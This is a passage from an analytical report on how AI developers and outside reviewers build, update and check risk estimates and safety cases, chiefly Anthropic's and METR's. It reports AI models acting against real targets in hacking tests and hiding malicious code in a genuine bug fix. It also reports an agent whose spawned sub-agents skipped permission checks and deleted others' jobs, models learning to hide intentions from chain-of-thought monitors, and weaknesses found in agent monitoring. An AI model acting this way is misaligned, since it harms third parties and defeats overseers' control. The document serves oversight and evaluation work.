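The time available is counted from the end of the evidence, not from publication. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published on 28 October 2025, described the risk from systems deployed that summer. Anthropic (2025) had focused largely on evidence up to 20 August, ten weeks earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed a window that ended on 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May, 64 days later. If risk had doubled every 89 days from 0.02, more than half of the 118 days available would have passed before anyone outside could read the estimate.

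### What the published doubling times measure

The 89-day doubling time comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days since 2019. In the formula, these doubling times give 118, 173 and 259 days, so the choice of starting year can more than double the apparent life of an estimate. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the measured horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. In May, the AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon, which requires success in 80% of attempts.

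None of these doubling times measures how fast risk grows. METR measures the time horizon on software tasks, while someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials and laboratory skills. A system that can work alone for twice as long may give that person no extra help. Help can also increase suddenly. If a crime has five difficult steps and the system can assist with only four, it may add almost nothing until a new version can do the fifth.

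The help also could not keep doubling indefinitely. At the hypothetical rate, 0.5 percentage points would grow past 100 after about 31 months, but a probability cannot exceed 100%. A developer can use a capability trend to decide when to measure the help again, but would need much better evidence to forecast harm from it.

### When the tests stop measuring

Measuring again works only if the tests can still detect an improvement. Suppose that the developer estimates the help with a set of test questions, and any system that adds 1 percentage point or more answers all of them. The system gets full marks in both month four and month eight, even though the risk has doubled from 0.04 to 0.08. Evaluators call such a test *saturated*. METR has this problem itself. In May 2026 it said that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

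Test saturation had already weakened Anthropic's February risk report. The company concluded that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its best system at the time, could not fully automate the work. According to METR, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work no longer distinguished between systems, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

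The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the system met the threshold.

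Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic went back to these five, who explained that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the system on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But questioning only the worrying answers can move the result in only one direction. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. Anthropic also opened the survey by telling staff that it was a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

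METR objected to the argument as well as to the survey, because AI systems could speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous even without full automation. For example, they might run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. This is reasonable evidence, but a release committee cannot have months of usage data on the day of release. METR's review ran from 6 March to 27 April, and by the time it finished, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview, to which neither the February report nor the review applied.

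By August, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily inside the company and does not plan to release it. According to thezvi, Anthropic introduced a harder test, CoBench, in which an AI system has to find the causes of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the tasks that Mythos Preview could do reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought that a system able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

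A new test can again show some improvement, but it has no past results from which to estimate a trend. Mythos 5, the newer of the two Mythos systems, scored lower than Mythos Preview. A general capability index put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress and suspects is too low. A developer that used the index to schedule its next review would wait much longer than one that used CoBench.

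### A rating that rose because of doubt

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misalignment changed several times in 2026. In April it called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk "low" in the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 but "very low" in the main text, then corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In its August risk report, which covered Mythos 5 and Model 2, it rated the risk "low".

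*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) attributes the August change chiefly to tests that the AI Security Institute ran from 25 to 28 July. Anthropic's report was meant to cover events only up to 15 July. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several AI systems, which had internet access and lacked some of their usual safeguards. In ten runs, a system acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the worst was an attempt to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for a piece of open-source software. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its report.

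The higher rating allowed for doubt about Anthropic's own argument, which probably still supported "very low". Such an allowance can be justified even if the most likely level of risk stays the same. Suppose that analysts still consider 0.02 added incidents a year most likely, but now see a 10% chance that their argument is wrong and the true figure is 0.4. The expected risk is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.058,

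which is over the limit. As capability grows, developers will have less experience of systems like their newest one, so this allowance for error should probably grow too.

thezvi thinks that "very low" was never available, because one of the report's own claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic might reply that "very low" described only misalignment that nobody had planned. He also notes that the report has no strict definition of either rating, and without one neither reading can be checked.

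### Calendar, trigger or margin

A developer can update its risk model on fixed dates, after particular events, or when the estimated risk gets too close to the limit. Current practice has examples of each.

Anthropic's February and August reports followed a schedule that allowed three to six months between reports. Scheduled reporting doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, so it can catch slow growth in the number of attackers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single system at its public release. Assessments at public release would miss a system like Model 2, which never reaches the public.

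But a fixed reporting schedule doesn't adjust to how fast capability grows. Suppose that the evidence is a month old when a report appears, the next report follows six months later, and the developer needs another month to act on it. The total delay is eight months, or two doublings, so the risk reaches 0.08 before the developer acts. With reports every three months, the delay is five months and the risk reaches only 0.048. In this example, the risk exceeds the limit under the longest interval that Anthropic's policy permits, but not under the shortest.

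Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April because Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than any earlier Anthropic system. Anthropic's safety case had relied partly on the argument that earlier systems had shown no sign of hidden aims in wide use, so a new one developed in a similar way probably had none either. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. It also had less confidence in its experiments on deliberately misaligned systems, because it had run them on much weaker versions of Claude. No scheduled report was due, but waiting until August would have left Anthropic's earlier assessment of this evidence in place for four months.

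Incidents, new tools and new access routes can also trigger an update. Anthropic raised its rating on 14 August, after the July hacking tests, and was still analysing the incident on 31 August. But a trigger works only if somebody notices it. The missing filters on the contractors' platforms led to no update for eleven months because nobody knew they were missing.

Old settings can also become dangerous without any new event. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended job on computers with very sensitive resources. Instructions left over from earlier work made it start further agents that skipped their permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of other computing jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

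Small changes can also add up without triggering a review. Suppose a developer reassesses the risk only when a new version is at least 25% more helpful to criminals than the previous one, and each version is 20% more helpful. The estimate is just under 0.05 after five versions and 0.06 after six, but none of them has triggered a review. The developer can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it fully analysed.

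Updating by margin means acting before the limit is reached. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is two years of progress compressed into one, and it is meant as a potential early warning. The danger Anthropic most wants to anticipate is a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in the effective scale of AI training within a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase, three normal years bring a 729-fold increase, so a thousandfold increase is only slightly more than three years of progress in one. The warning therefore comes well before the upper end of the range but not long before the lower end, especially if progress is accelerating. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, may be sensible.

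A developer can use the formula to set its own margin. With a total delay of eight months and a doubling time of four months, risk quadruples before the developer can act, so the initial risk should be no higher than 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. In the misuse example, that means letting through at most 1.25% of attempts. The calculation requires only the ratio of tolerated to current risk, so a developer could use it even if it distrusts its absolute figures. Ratings such as "low" don't supply that ratio, but a developer's experts might agree that they would accept up to three times the present risk. The estimate would then last 4 × log₂(3), or about 6.3 months.

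A developer needs all of these ways of updating because they fail in different circumstances. A margin is useless if the tests are saturated, because the estimate stops changing. With a scheduled review, somebody still has to look again, and a trigger such as a new system can bring the review forward.

### Why speed pulls in both directions

Fast-growing capability makes consistency more necessary because two teams that once shared assumptions soon hold different ones. The release committee's 5% rule and the monitoring team's alarm at 10 known bypasses a year both assume 0.5 percentage points of help, so both figures should fall as the help grows.

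| Months since the estimate | Help, in percentage points | Risk if 2% get past | Correct release threshold | Correct alarm, bypasses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 5% | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 5.3 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 2% | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.08 | 1.25% | 2.5 |

If the safety-case author updates the estimate of help after eight months and nobody tells the committee, the committee may approve a system that lets 5% through and adds 0.2 incidents a year, four times the limit. If nothing had changed, the committee could have safely used its old rule for years.

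Fixed human capacity can also fall behind, as it did with Anthropic's training environments. thezvi reports that Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 suspicious records of AI activity a week. If AI activity doubles every four months and the number of reviews stays the same, each review has to cover four times as much activity after eight months.

The opposite argument is that fast-growing capability makes it impractical for safety cases and deployment decisions to use identical risk models. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and METR took more than seven weeks to review one section of the February report. A team that discovers a serious jailbreak cannot wait that long to respond. If the jailbreak lets 8% of attempts through, the team should use 8% as the risk, even while the safety case still contains 2%. Requiring everyone to use the approved calculation would delay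 the response.

Before Anthropic deploys a system internally, it already carries out a review that takes much less time than a full report and consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the system. For Model 2, the company first allowed limited use in places with better controls. thezvi welcomes the review but objects that internal use may be the most dangerous stage, in which case the main assessment should come before it. A short review is easier to defend if, as with Model 2, it authorises only limited use while the developer collects the missing evidence.

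The two arguments are compatible because they concern different degrees of consistency. Rapid change makes it more important for everyone to share the same assumptions about the AI system, even though it makes working from a single document less practical.

### Would a shared list of assumptions be enough?

A developer could try to satisfy both arguments with a short list of key assumptions that the safety-case author, the release committee and the monitoring team all use. Each entry would give the assumed value, the evidence for it, the person responsible, the decisions that depend on it and an expiry date. Anyone could correct an entry the day they found an error, and the author could rewrite the full safety case later.

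The formula can be used to set the expiry dates. Suppose the developer measured the help at 0.5 percentage points on 1 March. At a four-month doubling time, the estimate lasts 5.3 months, and if the developer needs one month to respond, the entry expires around 10 July. From then until somebody measures again, every team would have to use the projected value, which would be just over 1 percentage point on the expiry date. Without this rule, people could ignore an expired entry as easily as an old safety case.

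The list works well for the Monday jailbreak. The monitoring team changes 2% to 8% and restricts access, the committee sees that its next release depends on the same figure, and the author revises the case over the following weeks. The list would also have helped with Mythos Preview if it had included the assumption that each new system resembles the last. If each entry had also listed its evidence, a reader in February would have seen that the unchanged claim about automated research now depended on 16 opinions instead of test results.

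But checking entries one at a time would miss combined changes, just as separate alarms for attempts and leaks do. Because attempts, leaks and help can all grow, the developer could let each rise by at most about 35% before someone has to act. Someone therefore has to maintain the calculation that connects the entries, even if the teams that use the list never see it.

The list alone would also not have shown that the filters were off on the contractors' platforms. Someone would have had to send a forbidden request through each route to see whether the filter blocked it.

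The July hacking tests are harder still to handle, because they cast doubt on Anthropic's whole argument more than on any single figure. The August report does claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, and thezvi rejects this. Nobody can measure whether such a general claim is true, but a developer can decide beforehand what to do when an incident counts against it. The developer might double every risk estimate until its analysts have examined the incident. In the misuse example, that would raise the estimate from 0.02 to 0.04, and at a four-month doubling time the analysts would have a little over five weeks before it reached the limit.

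## When may the models differ, and how can an outsider check?

The safety-case author, the release committee and the monitoring team could share a list of assumptions and still calculate risk in different ways. Some of those differences are useful. But a developer could use the arguments for them to excuse almost any gap between their models, so it matters how much difference each argument justifies.

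### The arguments for different models

A safety case needs a cautious figure, because its readers want to know how bad the risk could be. Someone who has to choose between safeguards needs a best estimate. Suppose the developer offers its AI system both as a public chatbot and as a service that other companies build into their software, with these invented figures for added incidents a year:

| | Chatbot | Business service | Total |
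|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Cautious figure | 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.048 |

The cautious figure for the business service is high only because the red team has hardly tested it. Staff have time to improve the safeguards on either the business service or the chatbot, which would halve the risk of the one they choose. If they use the cautious figures, they will choose the business service, where they expect to prevent 0.014 incidents a year, compared with 0.01 for the chatbot. On the best estimates, that choice prevents only 0.0025 incidents a year, while improving the chatbot would have prevented 0.0075.

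This is a good argument for two figures, but one model can supply both if it has a range for every input. Keeping the figures together also helps the red team decide where to test next, because it shows the wide gap for the business service. Staff who saw only the best estimates would miss that gap.

Another argument is that a second, independent model can expose errors that would go unnoticed with a shared one. If two teams each have a 20% chance of overlooking an access route and work independently, both will overlook it only 4% of the time. Real teams are seldom that independent. Both would probably get their list of routes from the same engineers. If one team misses the contractors' platform because it isn't on that list, the other will probably miss it too, so the chance that both miss it stays close to 20%. Someone also has to compare the two models and investigate the differences.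 Otherwise the developer has two estimates and can quote the lower one.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that outside reviewers work out the paths to harm for themselves and compare them with the developer's analysis, since people who start from somebody else's list tend to be biased by it. The reviewers then have an independent risk model, and the release committee can keep using the same model as the safety case.

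The argument from pressure is harder to answer. If a limit of 0.05 decides whether a product ships, people who want to ship it have a reason to argue the estimate down, as the German banks seem to have done with their default probabilities. A safety case that doesn't affect the release might escape this pressure, but the Basel Committee's reply also applies here, because nobody has much reason to correct a figure that nobody uses. Publishing a safety case also creates pressure. According to The Next Web, Claude's review of the August 2026 risk report revealed that Anthropic's decision to raise its rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. People evidently cared about the rating, though this doesn't show that anyone had a commercial motive. A better protection is to keep one model and give control of its inputs to people who gain nothing from the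 release.

Finally, fast decisions need simple tools. An engineer who discovers a jailbreak at night can follow a rule such as "close any access route on which more than 3 in 100 test requests get through", but can't rerun a full risk assessment. This is the best reason for the tools themselves to differ. But somebody still has to derive the threshold of 3 in 100 from the full model and update it when the inputs change.

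### When a difference does no harm

Suppose the release committee accepts only systems that let through at most 3% of attempts, although the safety case allows 5%. The committee will hold back a system that lets through 4%. The developer loses some revenue, but nobody faces more risk than the safety case allows. In general, a difference between the models is harmless if every system approved under the deployment model would also be approved under the safety-case model.

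The stricter rule stays within the safety case's limit only until attempts × help has grown by two-thirds. The safety case allows a release as long as attempts × leaks × help is no more than 0.05, so with leaks at 3%, attempts × help can be as high as 0.05 / 0.03 = 1.67. Today it is 200 × 0.005 = 1. If the help doubles every four months and attempts stay the same, it will reach the limit in 4 × log₂(1.67) months, or just under three.

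The developer therefore has to know in which direction the decision model errs and for how long, and has to write down why the models differ. With a note such as "3% instead of 5%, to allow for growth in help", a reviewer can do the calculation above. Written reasons would also have exposed the problem in the earlier case, where the author relied on the system being weak and the committee relied on its safeguards, because the two notes would have contradicted each other.

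The developer should also decide, before it knows the results, which model to follow when the two disagree. A sensible default is to stop a release or restrict access if either model supports doing so, but to release a system or loosen a safeguard only if both do. The engineer at night could then close a route using the simple rule alone, but would need the full model to reopen it.

This default blocks more safe systems than either model would alone. If each model wrongly blocks 10% of safe systems, and their errors are independent, together they block 19%. The default also doesn't work when every option carries some risk. Staff who must choose between the chatbot and the business service can't use the stricter model, because a pessimistic figure for one route draws effort away from the other. For such choices, they should use the best estimate.

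### Four checks

An outsider can check whether a developer meets these conditions by looking for signs that the deployment decision drew on the safety case, testing the case's assumptions, comparing its predictions with what happens, and finding out whether a worse result would change what the developer does.

To check the *trace* in the misuse example, a reviewer would ask for the minutes of the release meeting and look for the 2%, the 0.02 and the version of the AI system. The reviewer would also check dates, because the committee can't have relied on a safety case finished a week after the meeting. Published documents sometimes contain a partial trace. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low, the same rating as in its August risk report, and refers to that report for the reason. The match is useful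 to know, but anyone can copy a rating into a document, and a reader can't tell whether a higher rating would have stopped the release.

To check the *assumptions*, a reviewer has to test them on the system in use. For safeguards, this can take only a few requests. Suppose the safety case assumes that the filter on a route lets through 2% of forbidden requests. If a reviewer sends three unrelated forbidden requests and all three get through, the filter is almost certainly off, because a working filter would let all three through only about 8 times in a million. Three such requests through the contractors' platforms would probably have revealed the missing classifiers at Anthropic in May 2025.

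Monitoring takes longer to test. According to METR's list of publications, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. These tests show that an assumption like "monitoring would catch this" can be wrong at more than one company, but they don't measure how often an AI system would exploit the weaknesses.

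For a *prediction* check, the reviewer compares the safety case's forecasts with what monitoring finds. The misuse case predicts 4 successful bypasses a year. If the monitoring team catches nearly all of them, it should find nine or more in only about 2% of years, so nine would be a strong sign that the estimate is too low. It should also find none in only about 2% of years, so a reviewer should be suspicious of a year with none, which may mean that the logging isn't working.

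Reviewers already use such evidence informally. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR added that it would have been less confident if the system had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Capability forecasts are easier to check than harm forecasts because capability changes every few months. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had not expected AI to speed up research at Anthropic substantially. METR then found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times). If the help to criminals in the misuse example also grew twice as fast, doubling every two months instead of four, the estimate would stay valid for 2.6 months instead of 5.3. A developer that had written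 down its expected rate would know immediately which expiry dates to bring forward.

The *change* check is the most direct test of use. Before the red team reports, a reviewer asks each committee member to write down what they would do if 1%, 4%, 6% or 10% of attempts got through the safeguards. If they would release at every figure, the red team's result would not affect the decision. Members may find it easier to say they would delay a release than to delay one when the launch date is near, so the reviewer should also look for past releases that a bad result delayed. If there are none, the safeguards may have been good every time, or the committee may have ignored the results.

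The checks catch different failures. A committee that attaches a full copy of the safety case to its minutes but approves the release because the launch date has arrived would pass the trace check and fail the change check. Only testing assumptions can find an unlisted access route, and only if the tester looks beyond the developer's own list. None of the four checks would reveal that the AI system adds 2 percentage points to a criminal's chance of success instead of the 0.5 estimated from a trial. Incidents are too rare to expose that error, so a reviewer would have to repeat the trial.

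### What reviewers of the Gemini safety case could see

The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro worked almost entirely from published documents. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, for a combined total of roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

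The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for breaking a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence and searching for *defeaters*, doubts that could overturn a claim. Each reviewer read the case alone and noted concerns before the group discussed it. The team then tried to describe the system and its surroundings, worked out four paths to severe harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

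The reviewers couldn't do a trace check because they couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the release. They also couldn't properly check the safety case's assumptions, because it didn't define the system or its users. The safety case relied on ordinary human oversight, but the reviewers found no account of who had to approve what, or how fast anyone could intervene.

The reviewers also looked for a period of validity. Gemini's model card, the published summary of the system, describes alert thresholds. If a system stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind assumes that systems it develops before the next regular round of testing won't reach the dangerous level either. This safety margin works only if capability can't grow from the alert threshold to the dangerous level between rounds. The reviewers wanted the developer to justify that period.

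They judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the stealth of a top human expert on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. One counter-case is that evidence about one version guarantees nothing about the next unless the developer controls changes and repeats its tests.

Some of this criticism may be unfair to a research paper, because the reviewers applied the standard they considered right for a document that supports a deployment decision. They also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. Because the right standard depends on a document's purpose, they want a developer to state at the outset whether a safety case is a deployment justification, a sketch of a method or exploratory research.

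Their other recommendations would make most of the four checks possible. A developer should name the decision the safety case supports, the exact version of the system and the conditions of use. It should identify the weakest parts of its argument, the evidence that would overturn it and the changes that would invalidate it. Reviewers should be able to run tests themselves, or at least read logs and see evidence that the safeguards were switched on in the setting the case describes. If the developer has to keep some evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument.

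The reviewers would also like reviews to be an exchange with the case's writers. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early because it had no system description and asked for one, instead of spending months reconstructing it. Their one round of review took four person-months, and they leave open whether a review could fit a commercial release schedule.

### METR's assurance checklist

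METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage. It began on 20 August 2025 with an unredacted draft and a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It then asked Anthropic to complete an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why.

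The assumptions included that no training had silently reduced the system's dangerous abilities, that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform in tests, and that METR knew about every tool or setting that would make it more capable. Several assumptions concerned the *chain of thought*, the reasoning the system writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes the system for writing down such intentions, it may learn to hide them from the monitors.

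Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This assumption check exposed the error only because METR did not accept the first answer. Anthropic kept its overall conclusion, and METR still agreed with it, partly because the systems had limited capabilities.

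To check the other answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic let METR contact staff privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. One interview is a weak check. If a quarter of the relevant staff knew something that contradicted an answer, one interview would have a 25% chance of revealing it, while ten would have a 94% chance.

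METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so the public knows the questions but not what Anthropic confirmed. METR also could not directly verify the estimates of how much computing power, adjusted for better methods, separated one system from the next. It criticised the report for not making clear which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. Without that information, an outsider can't do a change check on the argument, let alone on the decision.

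### Claude as an internal reviewer

When Claude reviewed the August 2026 risk report, it had direct access to Anthropic's internal records, which none of these reviewers had. Claude also worked quickly enough that a developer could repeat such a review for every release and major change.

People may mistake a fast search for a complete one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July the company relied on an AI agent to find the test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth intrusion into a real organisation's systems, from January 2026, three months before the earliest of the other cases.

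Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This search is more reassuring than the July one because it was larger, but Claude still saw only the transcripts that the first scan flagged. The fourth incident was discovered because staff had to prepare evidence for an outsider, so outside review can help even before the reviewer has read anything.

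### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Later that month, several companies pledged in the White House accord to work with external auditors or evaluators.

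Anthropic says embedded evaluators can follow its decisions about building and deploying systems, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. That is the access a reviewer needs for the trace and change checks. But the company acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

There is also no settled way to pay independent evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists independence among its criteria, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company. A large firm may not depend on one client's fees, but it could still hesitate to publish something that would make it lose the contract.

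METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, has gone further. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and broadly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can publicly object to a redaction it thinks is excessive, without revealing the redacted content, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

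This is a large change in terms. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment under a contract that let Anthropic veto publication. Their review was published five days after the announcement, but they had agreed to the terms before it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, when a developer can veto publication, readers can't know whether it has blocked other reviews.

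Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that supervisors place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can raise a bank's capital requirement or withdraw its permission to use a model. METR can publish what it finds, but the decision stays with Anthropic.

Publication also helps outsiders less when most of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. However, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, much as the Gemini reviewers recommend.

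Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. The second concern bears on safety, because faster competitors would add to the danger METR was assessing. He also said that METR's work had begun well before the pledge on embedded evaluators and was separate from it, so it is not evidence of how the new arrangement performs.

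That November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Five days before, METR had said it was plausible that earlier systems already met it. An outsider still can't tell whether METR's finding changed the company's mind. Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion on its own, since McCandlish had already promised an internal analysis. An evaluator who had followed the internal discussion could tell which happened, and whether any decision about training or release changed as a result.
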